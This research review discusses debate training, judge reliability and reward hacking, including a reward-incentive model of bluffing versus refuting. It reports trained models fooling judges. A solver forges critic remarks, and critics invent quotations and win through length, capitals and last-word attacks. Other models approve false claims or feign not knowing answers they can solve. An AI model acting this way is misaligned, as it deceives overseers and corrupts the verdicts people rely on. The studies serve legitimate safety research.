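To track the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient. If 80 percent of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 80 percent of the time but provides no information. The coefficient exposes such a judge. With TP and FP for the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN for the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that it rejects, it is

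(TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The measure of how well verdicts match the truth equals 1 when every verdict is right and is near 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It fell steadily when the solver trained alone but stayed high much longer in debate.

Some of that difference may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep the two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A solver-only run at the same pace would show how much Bob delayed reward hacking.

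They also had Alices and Bobs from nearby stages of training play each other. Early in training, newer versions of each player did better against a fixed opponent. After about 40 percent of training, neither player was clearly improving, and there was no clear sign of cycling.

### What the solver learned without an opponent

When Alice trained alone, she began inserting comments into her solutions as if the judge or Bob had written them, though Bob was not taking part. Such comments appeared in about 90 percent of her solutions after 30 percent of the training, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent of the training. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

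One of the published examples is a problem about nine numbered letters. During the day, a boss puts them on top of a pile in order, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, letter 8 has already been typed. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters after lunch. Alice assumes that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch. That leaves one order for each possible set of untyped letters from 1 to 7, so she answers 2⁷ = 128.

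But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may type some older letters before it arrives. If k older letters remain at lunch, there are k + 2 possibilities, because letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be absent. Adding up the possibilities for every set of remaining letters gives 704. Alice followed her wrong answer with invented remarks from Bob, including "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge accepted it.

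In debate, Alice didn't develop this habit, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped or left unjustified. He also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely won him a majority of the verdicts. His usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, which he did often early in training but rarely later, because his reward was higher when the judge rejected Alice's answer.

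Sometimes Bob failed to mislead the judge. On a problem about logarithms, Alice correctly found the solutions x = 64 and x = ¼. Bob accused her of contradicting herself about when a formula applies. The judge worked through his objection, found that it didn't affect the answer, and sided with Alice.

### Winning by length and volume

Bob misled the judge much more without a word limit. In preliminary runs, his critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge favored long critiques. Correct solutions had little protection, even though they had no flaws for him to point out. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed.

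Even with limits, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Kenton and colleagues conclude that critics will probably exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. A word limit restricts them but leaves the judge's bias toward length in place. People added it after they understood the trick, as they did with the rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it was behind. A drawback of the limit is that a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

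Bob also has the advantage of moving second. He can tailor his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write one that will withstand any critique he might think of. Kenton and colleagues accept part of this as intended, because it forces Alice to be very convincing. They compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and say he may even lie. But a court can tolerate such an attorney only if the judge gives little weight to bad arguments.

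The task also makes valid criticism less useful. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with faulty reasoning may still reach the right answer. When Bob finds a real flaw, the judge may have to solve the problem to know whether the flaw made the answer wrong.

A further experiment suggests that Bob could recognize the truth more easily than he could persuade the judge of it. The researchers froze Alice and trained Bob with the known answers. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too noisy or too stubborn. Of the five conditions for the truth to win, the judge's ability to recognize it seems to have been the weak one here.

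### A weaker judge and one more reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems on its own. Its verdicts now deteriorated fastest when Alice trained alone, more slowly when Bob could criticize her, and slowest when she could also reply to his criticism. With this extra reply, Alice became nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as she had under the normal judge without the reply. In preliminary tests, the extra reply did not help the normal judge.

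Against the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed. He made up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and he easily swayed the judge when she couldn't reply. When she could, she used bold type, capitals and accusations of her own, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without her reply. This may be because a false quotation is easy to expose once somebody objects to it.

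Training also overcame instructions to deceive. In one version, the researchers told Alice to give a convincing wrong answer. At first she obeyed, sometimes clumsily, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." But she gradually learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The researchers think solving the problem was the easier way to win. This result favors the truth, but the test is mild, because a model that lies only when instructed to has no goal of its own that lying would serve.

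Bob did not become more honest in the same way. When the researchers told him to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

### Worse verdicts, better answers

The same combination appeared in a smaller experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. The researchers trained the model Qwen3-30B as both solver and critic on the harder problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. The frozen judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer of two formats, the solver replied to the first critique, and the critic then made a final statement.

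After about 50 training steps in this format, the judge's verdicts became far less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate, in harsh, emotional language. It often agreed at first that the solution looked right, then attacked it only in the final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver's accuracy on new problems still kept rising, and ended up between that of a solver trained alone on the judge's verdicts and that of one trained on known answers.

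This is possible because the solver makes several attempts at each problem, and training reinforces those that score above their average. Suppose the judge accepts a correct solution with probability a and an incorrect one with probability b. A correct attempt scores a − b more than an incorrect one on average. Bluffing can lower both a and b and still leave a difference between them, as in these invented figures.

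| | a | b | a − b | Judge's accuracy if 80% of solutions are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns to bluff | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 86% |
| After it learns | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 42% |
| When it wins almost every debate | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 21% |

In the second row, the judge is wrong more than half the time, but correct solutions still earn more than incorrect ones. The research group Arcadia Alignment makes the same point: a solver can improve without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as the judge's verdicts are informative on average. In the third row, the solver has nothing to learn from. If the judge accepts 2 percent of solutions whatever their quality, it rejects all eight attempts at a problem about 85 percent of the time, and any differences in reward the rest of the time are due to luck. This would explain why Alice's accuracy collapsed when Bob had no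 word limit.

The harm from spurious objections therefore depends on what the judge is for. Developers who want only a better solver can tolerate a judge that rejects most correct answers, as long as it rejects wrong ones even more often. Anyone who wants to rely on the verdicts can't tolerate such a judge, because it is no longer complete, meaning that it no longer reliably accepts correct answers.

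The researchers blame two features of the game. The critic gains from every rejection, even when the solution is correct, and it speaks last. The researchers suggest having both players make their final statements at the same time, or penalizing a critic when the solver shows that an objection is baseless.

Kenton and colleagues' results are preliminary. The main plots come from a single random seed, and they had put more work into the prompts for debate than for the solver-only comparison. When they also used Qwen3-30B as the judge, it judged almost perfectly at the start, and the training methods gave similar accuracies. The critic still learned to bluff, but more slowly and to a lesser extent. They also say the solver had nearly mastered MATH before training, which they think is why its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens.

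### Does training the critic help?

Arcadia Alignment studied the same question without updating any model. For each of 28 problems, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This cost about $500 per problem. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, served as the judge and estimated the probability that each solution was correct. Arcadia could then put pressure on the solver by choosing, from n random solutions, the one the judge rated most likely to be correct, and on the critic by choosing the most damaging of m random critiques.

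Without a critic, more pressure on the solver lowered its accuracy on programming problems, even as the judge's approval rose. On visual puzzles, the same pressure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding an ordinary critique made the judge harder to exploit on the programming problems and on formal proofs, but choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no difference to the solver's overall accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the most damaging one usually added little.

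A stronger critic did help on some programming problems, mainly by finding inputs on which the program fails. In one problem, a token moves at random between neighboring points on a star-shaped network, and the program has to calculate the average number of steps needed to visit every point. The solver guessed a formula from a single example. For a center with two neighbors, the formula gives 6. A weak critic checked this case, also got 6, and left the judge 59 percent confident in the solution. A stronger critic said that the right value was 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

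The correct value is 5. The first step always reaches one of the two neighbors. After that, each trip back through the center takes two steps and has an even chance of reaching the other neighbor, which adds four steps on average. So the stronger critic was right that the formula fails on this input but miscalculated the correct value. The judge reached the right verdict, but it relied on the critic's number without checking it. A critic could fool such a judge just as easily by giving a false value for a correct formula.

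A rebuttal improved accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs, where the solver won more often but was right less often. Letting the solver speak last can also help it defend a wrong answer, so it does not always solve the problem of spurious objections, even though it worked with DeepMind's weakened judge.

The group's null result seems to conflict with preliminary runs at DeepMind, where Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not learn were no better than no critic. They concluded that the critic, Bob, has to train along with the solver, Alice. The difference may lie in how strongly the solver was optimized against the judge. The best of 20 random draws from 50 solutions is the judge's overall favorite only about a third of the time. Long training optimizes much harder and can teach the solver tricks that work on any problem. The solver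 can also learn to get around a fixed critic, which is then just another frozen part of the reward. Arcadia Alignment suggests that training the critic may start to help only once the solver has learned to exploit an ordinary one.

### Which of a judge's errors does training find?

A judge can have many errors that never matter. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied this with programs that allow or block an action depending on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. A model had to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. With only 124,416 possible combinations, the researchers could calculate exactly how good every explanation was. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on verifiers with known flaws. The model's true score was 0.731 before training.

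| Verifier | True score after training |
|---|---|
| No flaws | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Doesn't penalize irrelevant features | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks only that the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Misreads whether each feature was cited 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Lacks one of the program's rules | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 |

The verifier that didn't penalize irrelevant features taught the model to pad its explanations, one of which cited eight features when only three mattered. In the first of the two runs, this verifier gave the final explanations an average score of 0.940, while their true score had fallen to 0.667. The verifier that lacked a rule did no measurable harm. It scored many explanations too low but still ranked the better ones higher, and this kind of training mostly uses the ranking.

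For the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that were too generous did 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that were too strict. A replication found a ratio of 3.2 but was too imprecise to confirm the size of the difference. Arunkumar and colleagues explain that a strict error only withholds reward from good behavior, while a generous error rewards some bad behavior, so the model moves toward that behavior if it can. One model, for example, padded its explanations enough to do clear damage only after extra preparatory training had made it more competent.

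The researchers therefore advise choosing a verifier that errs on the strict side. That is sensible when a solver trains alone, but a critic benefits when the judge wrongly rejects a correct solution. If the judge does so whenever a critique is long and angry, the critic will look for that weakness, which is of no use to a solver. Debate exposes more of the solver's false claims, but it also rewards the critic for finding errors in the judge that would otherwise only have slowed learning.

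A better judge makes fewer errors for a deceiver to find. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with a verifier checking each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they measured how often three stronger judges all agreed that the model didn't deserve the credit it had just begun to get for a criterion.

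| Verifier used in training | Undeserved new credit, medicine | Undeserved new credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weaker verifier gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions. For example, they accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that were merely on the right topic. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the end.

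Answers that exploit one judge may also win over others. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when a model was trained with the stronger verifier, strong judges using the list of criteria preferred its answers, while judges without the list preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise. The list rewarded answers for what they mentioned and did little to penalize errors. Every judge that followed it shared this weakness, so adding more judges with the same instructions would not have helped.

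Tricks can also carry over from one question to another. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, the solver trained on known answers did clearly worse on new problems. The reward that a solver earned from the judge fell much less. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each one. If so, what a deceiver learns may generalize better than what an honest solver learns, and a trick that a frozen judge never learns to resist can work on every question.

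### An opponent or an updated judge?

The obvious alternative to adding an opponent is to keep correcting the judge. Kenton and colleagues think an opponent is more likely to keep working as models become more capable, because it uses the model's own abilities to help the judge, so each improvement in the solver also improves the critic. They expect a model trained strongly enough to find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something is added to prevent this.

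An updated judge, by contrast, needs someone to tell it when it was wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show why the training record alone can't reveal these errors. They consider a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If it accepts a share p of all answers, and a share q of the accepted ones are wrong, the model is correct with probability p(1 − q). If training raises p from 0.70 to 0.80 and q from 0.10 to 0.25, the average reward rises, but the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.63 to 0.60.

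The training record contains the answers and the verdicts, and it would look the same whichever accepted answers were wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that no procedure using this record alone can reliably detect the errors, or guarantee to reduce them without also reducing correct answers. To do either, developers need audits that reveal whether some of the accepted answers are correct. The result supports DeepMind's preference to some extent, because a critic adds information that the verdicts don't contain. But an objection can serve as an audit only if the judge can check it, and a false quotation in capital letters adds nothing to what the judge knows about the answer.

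DeepMind's own results are evidence against relying on an opponent. The abilities that help a critic find real flaws also help it make baseless objections sound convincing, and a frozen judge gets no better at telling valid objections from baseless ones. The critic's advantage was large enough that the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, and a more capable critic may find ways to mislead the judge within that limit.

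An updated judge would also easily learn to ignore many of the observed tricks. Length, capital letters and a sudden change of opinion in the final statement are obvious patterns, and the judge would learn from problems with known answers that they are weak evidence of whether a solution is wrong. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, the debaters' stock opening stopped being a problem once the judge trained too. Developers could therefore use an opponent for the hard questions and update the judge on questions whose answers they know.

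An opponent that shares the solver's weights may share its blind spots, so both can overlook the same mistake. Kenton and colleagues also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try as hard as they can to win. Models that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so debate training has to start with models that aren't inclined to do this. Debate training is also slower than training a solver alone.

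Kenton and colleagues did not compare debate with updating the judge during training, so their expectation that debate will scale better remains untested. They studied only math problems, where the judge can often check an objection by repeating a calculation. They expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones on subjective questions, where there is no calculation to repeat.

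## A race between bluffing and learning to refute

DeepMind's critic could be rewarded for baseless objections because the judge sometimes accepted them. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) removed that possibility by using a program, the checker, as the judge, which accepts only valid refutations. But the checker can't confirm that a claim is true, so a model can still earn reward by approving a false one. This setup isolates the last of the five conditions, that refuting must earn more reward than bluffing.

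### What each answer pays

The model receives a short Python function and a description of what the function should do. It labels the function "correct" or "buggy", and if it chooses "buggy", it must also give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. For example, one function should return the nth term of a sequence that starts at a and grows by d each time, but it computes a + (n − 2)d instead of a + (n − 1)d. The input a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2 is a valid counterexample because the function returns 7 instead of 9.

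The checker runs the function and a correct reference version on the same input and compares the results. The payments are as follows.

| Answer | On a buggy program | On a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | b | b |
| "Buggy", with a valid counterexample | r | cannot happen |
| "Buggy", with an invalid counterexample | 0 | 0 |

A bluff here means calling a buggy program correct, which always earns b. Bottman and Oblomkov could have caught these bluffs by running hidden tests, but chose not to so that each buggy program would stand for one whose bug the tests miss.

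### When refuting pays better

Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that are valid. On a buggy program, the model earns p·r on average by trying to refute and b by bluffing, so refuting earns it more if p·r > b.

The training algorithm, GRPO, makes the same comparison. It samples several answers to each question, eight in this study, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If k of n answers attempt a refutation and the rest bluff, the expected average is [k·p·r + (n − k)·b]/n. Subtracting this from p·r gives an attempt's expected advantage:

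(n − k)/n · (p·r − b).

A bluff's expected advantage is k/n · (b − p·r). So whenever a group contains both bluffs and refutations, training favors refuting on average if p·r > b, and bluffing if p·r < b.

Suppose p = 0.66 and r = 1. If b = 0.6, a group with four attempts and four bluffs averages 0.63, so an attempt scores 0.03 above average and a bluff 0.03 below. If b = 0.7, the average is 0.68 and an attempt scores 0.02 below average. Training then teaches the model to bluff, unless practice raises p above 0.7.

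Many versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, but Bottman and Oblomkov didn't. They calculate that doing so would have moved the threshold for one of their models from p·r = b to about r = b, but they didn't test this.

### Where the threshold fell

According to the rule, the threshold is at p·r/b = 1. Most of the evidence comes from logic puzzles written in a simple language called Datalog, which are easy to generate and to check exactly. A puzzle lists facts and rules, such as "p1 and p2 imply p3", and asks whether a goal follows from them. The researchers gave a reward of b for the answer "it follows" even without a valid proof, so that this answer would stand in for "correct". To refute that answer, the model has to list everything that does follow, and the checker verifies the list.

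They used a model with 3 billion parameters for the puzzles, whose proofs were two or three levels deep, and two models with 3 billion and 3.8 billion parameters for code. A fourth model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved grade-school math problems and could get a guaranteed reward by answering "I don't know".

A run counts as honest if, at the end, the model still gives the honest answer to at least 60 percent of false claims, and as collapsed if it does so for at most 20 percent. In the math task, the measure is the share of problems the model answers.

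| Task and model | p before training | Every run collapsed at p·r/b = | Every run stayed honest at p·r/b = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level puzzles | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Two-level puzzles, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Three-level puzzles | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Three-level puzzles, after extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
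| Math with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 collapsed, which is good support for a rule with no adjustable constants. The threshold's location is less precisely known, because many of these entries rest on a single run and the gaps for code are wide.

In the math task, collapse means that the model answers "I don't know" to problems it can solve. Under the harshest penalty for wrong answers, it gave that answer to at least 99 percent of the problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

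### Practice against random pay

Because the checker rewards only valid refutations, training can raise p. If p·r overtakes b while the model is still trying to refute, honesty can recover. If the attempts die out first, training has none left to reinforce. When only one answer in a hundred is an attempt, 92 percent of groups of eight contain none. All the answers in those groups get the same reward, b, so the model learns nothing from them.

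To test whether improvement at refuting saved some runs, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery. It gave a reward of r for any attempted refutation of a false claim, valid or not, with a probability equal to the model's starting p. The average reward was initially the same as with the checker, but getting better at refuting no longer increased it.

| Puzzles | p·r/b at the start | Honest answers at the end, real checker | Honest answers at the end, random pay |
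|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level | 0.80 | 0% (2 seeds) | 0% (1 seed) |
| Two-level | 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% (1 seed) |
| Two-level | 0.95 | 68–85% (4 seeds) | at most 1% (4 seeds) |
| Three-level | 0.92 | 20–47% (3 seeds) | at most 0.2% (3 seeds) |
| Two-level | 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% (1 seed) |

All nine random-pay runs below the threshold collapsed. Of the nine matching runs with a real checker, five ended honest, two collapsed and two fell in between. In the four two-level runs at 0.95, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. The model could have raised p by attempting easier puzzles, but this explains only about 1 point of the 12-point rise in valid refutations during training, and the other 11 came from the model getting better.

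The three-level runs at 0.92 are close to the example with b = 0.7, since p started at 0.66 and had to exceed 0.72. It passed 0.72 between steps 20 and 40, but by step 40 the models gave honest answers to only 4 to 15 percent of false claims. They then improved slowly, and none had reached 60 percent by step 160.

So practice rescues only runs that start slightly below the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov built a mathematical model of the race and fitted it to runs outside this band. For two-level puzzles, the model predicts no chance of success at 0.80, a 15 to 59 percent chance at 0.93, and near-certain success at 0.95. Before the three-level runs at 0.92 finished, it predicted a 4 to 13 percent chance of success for each.

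Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, studied a similar collapse, but there the guaranteed reward was for a behavior they wanted. A small network could get a reward of 1 for solving a maze or a smaller reward for walking to a safe square. When the safe square's reward was 0.3 or more, ordinary training soon taught the network to always walk there. They attribute this to the training signal fading when a model almost always makes the same choice. To fix this, they train on the logarithm of the success rate, which keeps the push toward success strong even when success is rare. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't try this remedy on bluffing.

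### Why runs above the threshold dip first

The simple rule leaves out the correct programs. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and training pushes the model toward it. Updates on correct programs also change what the model answers on buggy ones, so at first they encourage bluffing. The corrected condition for honesty to rise is

p̃·r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W_o·c)/(W_t·b).

Here p̃ is the model's success rate at refuting, weighted toward the buggy programs on which it still gives both answers. W_t measures how undecided the model is about buggy programs, and W_o does the same for correct ones. Each program adds h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model calls it buggy. This term is ¼ when the model is equally likely to give either answer and 0 when it always gives the same one. The difference in reward between the right and wrong answers on a correct program is c, which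 equals b in the code task. The factor s compares how much an update on a correct program changes the answers on buggy programs with how much an update on another buggy program changes them.

For Qwen2.5-Coder, W_o/W_t was 1.04 before training and s was 0.89, so κ was about 0.9, and honesty could rise from the first step only if p̃·r/b was above about 1.9. As the model's confidence about correct programs grows, W_o and κ both shrink. A run in which p̃·r/b starts between 1 and 1 + κ therefore moves toward bluffing at first and turns back later, if enough attempts survive.

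With p·r/b = 1.25, the share of buggy programs that Qwen2.5-Coder called buggy fell from 66 percent to zero at step 30, then recovered to 39 percent by step 100. The puzzle models dipped much less at this ratio. When the researchers trained the coder on buggy programs alone, κ was zero and the dip disappeared, with the model calling 92 percent of buggy programs buggy at step 10. But with no correct programs in its training, it also called every correct program buggy by step 30.

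The dip also explains why practice rescues so few runs below the threshold, because it makes attempts rare before the model has time to improve. The formula predicts only the direction of a step, and it uses an average in place of each program's separate influence on every other program. For the two-level puzzles, it predicted the turn back toward honesty 4 to 8 steps too early, even after the researchers allowed for the optimizer's momentum.

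### Paying too much for refutations

Training on buggy programs also changes the model's answers on correct ones. If r is much larger than b, the push toward "buggy" outweighs what the model learns from the correct programs. From measurements before training, the researchers estimated that this happens above a p·r/b of about 2.2 for both code models, and they ran each model once below that value and once above it.

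| | Qwen2.5-Coder: buggy programs called buggy | Qwen2.5-Coder: correct programs called correct | Phi-3.5-mini: buggy programs called buggy | Phi-3.5-mini: correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| p·r/b = 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| p·r/b = 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

Half of the test programs were correct, so Qwen2.5-Coder's overall accuracy rose from 73 to about 77 percent at a reward ratio of 2 but fell to 69 percent at a ratio of 3, even though the model found the most bugs at 3.

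The checker would reject every counterexample against a correct program, so these false accusations wouldn't fool anyone who waits for its result. But a rejected counterexample doesn't show that the program is correct, because about a quarter of the trained models' counterexamples against buggy programs also failed, and a customer couldn't tell those cases from false accusations.

Not rewarding "correct" at all wouldn't solve this, because the model would then have no incentive to approve a good program. Withholding reward from unproven answers does work for the puzzles, where either answer can come with a proof. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only valid proofs and refutations, the model stayed at least 90 percent honest.

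Training a model only on flawed examples can make it more likely to change correct ones. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, trained models to repair buggy programs and rewarded repairs that passed tests. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model left 30.6 percent of correct programs unchanged when asked to fix them, compared with 19.3 percent afterward. When they also rewarded it for changing only the lines that needed repair, the share rose to 48 percent, although training still included no correct programs.

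*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a more extreme case. After learning to imitate counterexamples, a model went from recognizing 27 percent of true theorems to recognizing none. Further training with a checker raised this to 65 percent when only the final outcome earned reward, but to 34 percent when the model also got partial credit. Bottman and Oblomkov point out that the model gets this partial credit for a well-formed counterexample even if the checker rejects it.

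### Paying generously first

A developer who wants to end up with a low r can start with a higher one, wait for p to rise, and then lower r once p·r > b holds at the lower value. In the example with p = 0.66 and b = 0.7, an r of 1.5 makes refuting worthwhile. If practice then raises p to 0.77, the developer can return to r = 1 and refuting will still be better for the model than bluffing. By then the model has also settled on its answers to true claims, so there should be little or no dip.

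Bottman and Oblomkov trained the two-level model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut r to the value that would have given a ratio of 0.95 at the start. Over the next 100 steps, the model answered 89 to 99 percent of false claims honestly. All four models trained at 0.95 from the start fell to between 6 and 48 percent before they recovered. When the first 100 steps used random rewards instead, p didn't rise, and after the cut the model fell to 29 percent before ending at 83 percent.

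The schedule mattered more for the three-level puzzles. Training first rewarded only valid proofs and refutations, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. It then switched to the rewards under which none of the three untrained models had stayed honest. In three runs from this improved model, honesty never fell below 67 percent and ended at 78 to 82 percent.

They didn't test the schedule on code, where it would be harder to use because the ratio has to be above about 2.1 to avoid the early dip and below about 2.2 to avoid false accusations. That leaves very little room for a generous phase.

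### A collapsed model still represents the truth

A model that approves every claim may have lost the ability to tell true from false, or it may still have that ability but no longer show it in its answers. To find out, Bottman and Oblomkov used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They fitted it to the two-level model before reinforcement learning, when it could tell with 99 percent accuracy whether a goal followed, and then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models.

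The probe still gave a random true claim a higher score than a random false one 92 to 99 percent of the time. But the false claims' scores had risen so much that the probe's original cutoff classified 55 to 98 percent of them as true. A new probe fitted to each collapsed model was at least 97.5 percent accurate. Overseers could therefore recover the truth from these models with some labeled examples, but the old cutoff would often mislead them.

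Bottman and Oblomkov argue that this justifies calling the behavior bluffing. It shows that training changed what the models report more than what they represent, at least on these puzzles. But a classifier's success doesn't establish that the model intends to deceive anyone.

### Larger models and better-hidden bugs

The study covers small models, short training runs and mostly artificial tasks. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge programs from programming contests. Here too, a counterexample can prove that a program fails, but nothing the model submits can prove that it works. In a trial run, they rewarded the model only for the right verdict. Since 85 percent of the training programs were faulty, the model could do well by guessing, and it largely stopped running tests. Its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56 and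 58 percent.

They then made most of the reward for rejecting a program depend on a working counterexample. Across their tests, the share of faulty programs that the model broke rose from 41 percent to 63 percent. Unlike Bottman and Oblomkov, they rewarded an approval only if the program had passed the official tests.

Their hardest test set contains 1,046 programs that had passed the standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. About half of the model's counterexamples to these programs worked before training, and about two thirds worked afterward. GPT-5.5's worked about 86 percent of the time without tools. With r = 1, a reward of 0.6 for an unchecked approval would therefore favor bluffing in the untrained model and refuting in the trained model and GPT-5.5.

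Both studies also rely on a fixed, exact checker that compares each program with a correct one. A customer who needs a contractor to write the program has no correct version to compare it with.

The bugs in these experiments also don't get harder to find as the model improves. A deceiver trained to hide its bugs would lower p while practice raised it. If p fell from 0.86 to 0.5, a reward of 0.6 for unchecked approval would favor bluffing instead of refuting. With an obfuscated argument, whose flaw nobody can locate, p is close to zero, and almost any such reward trains the model to approve.
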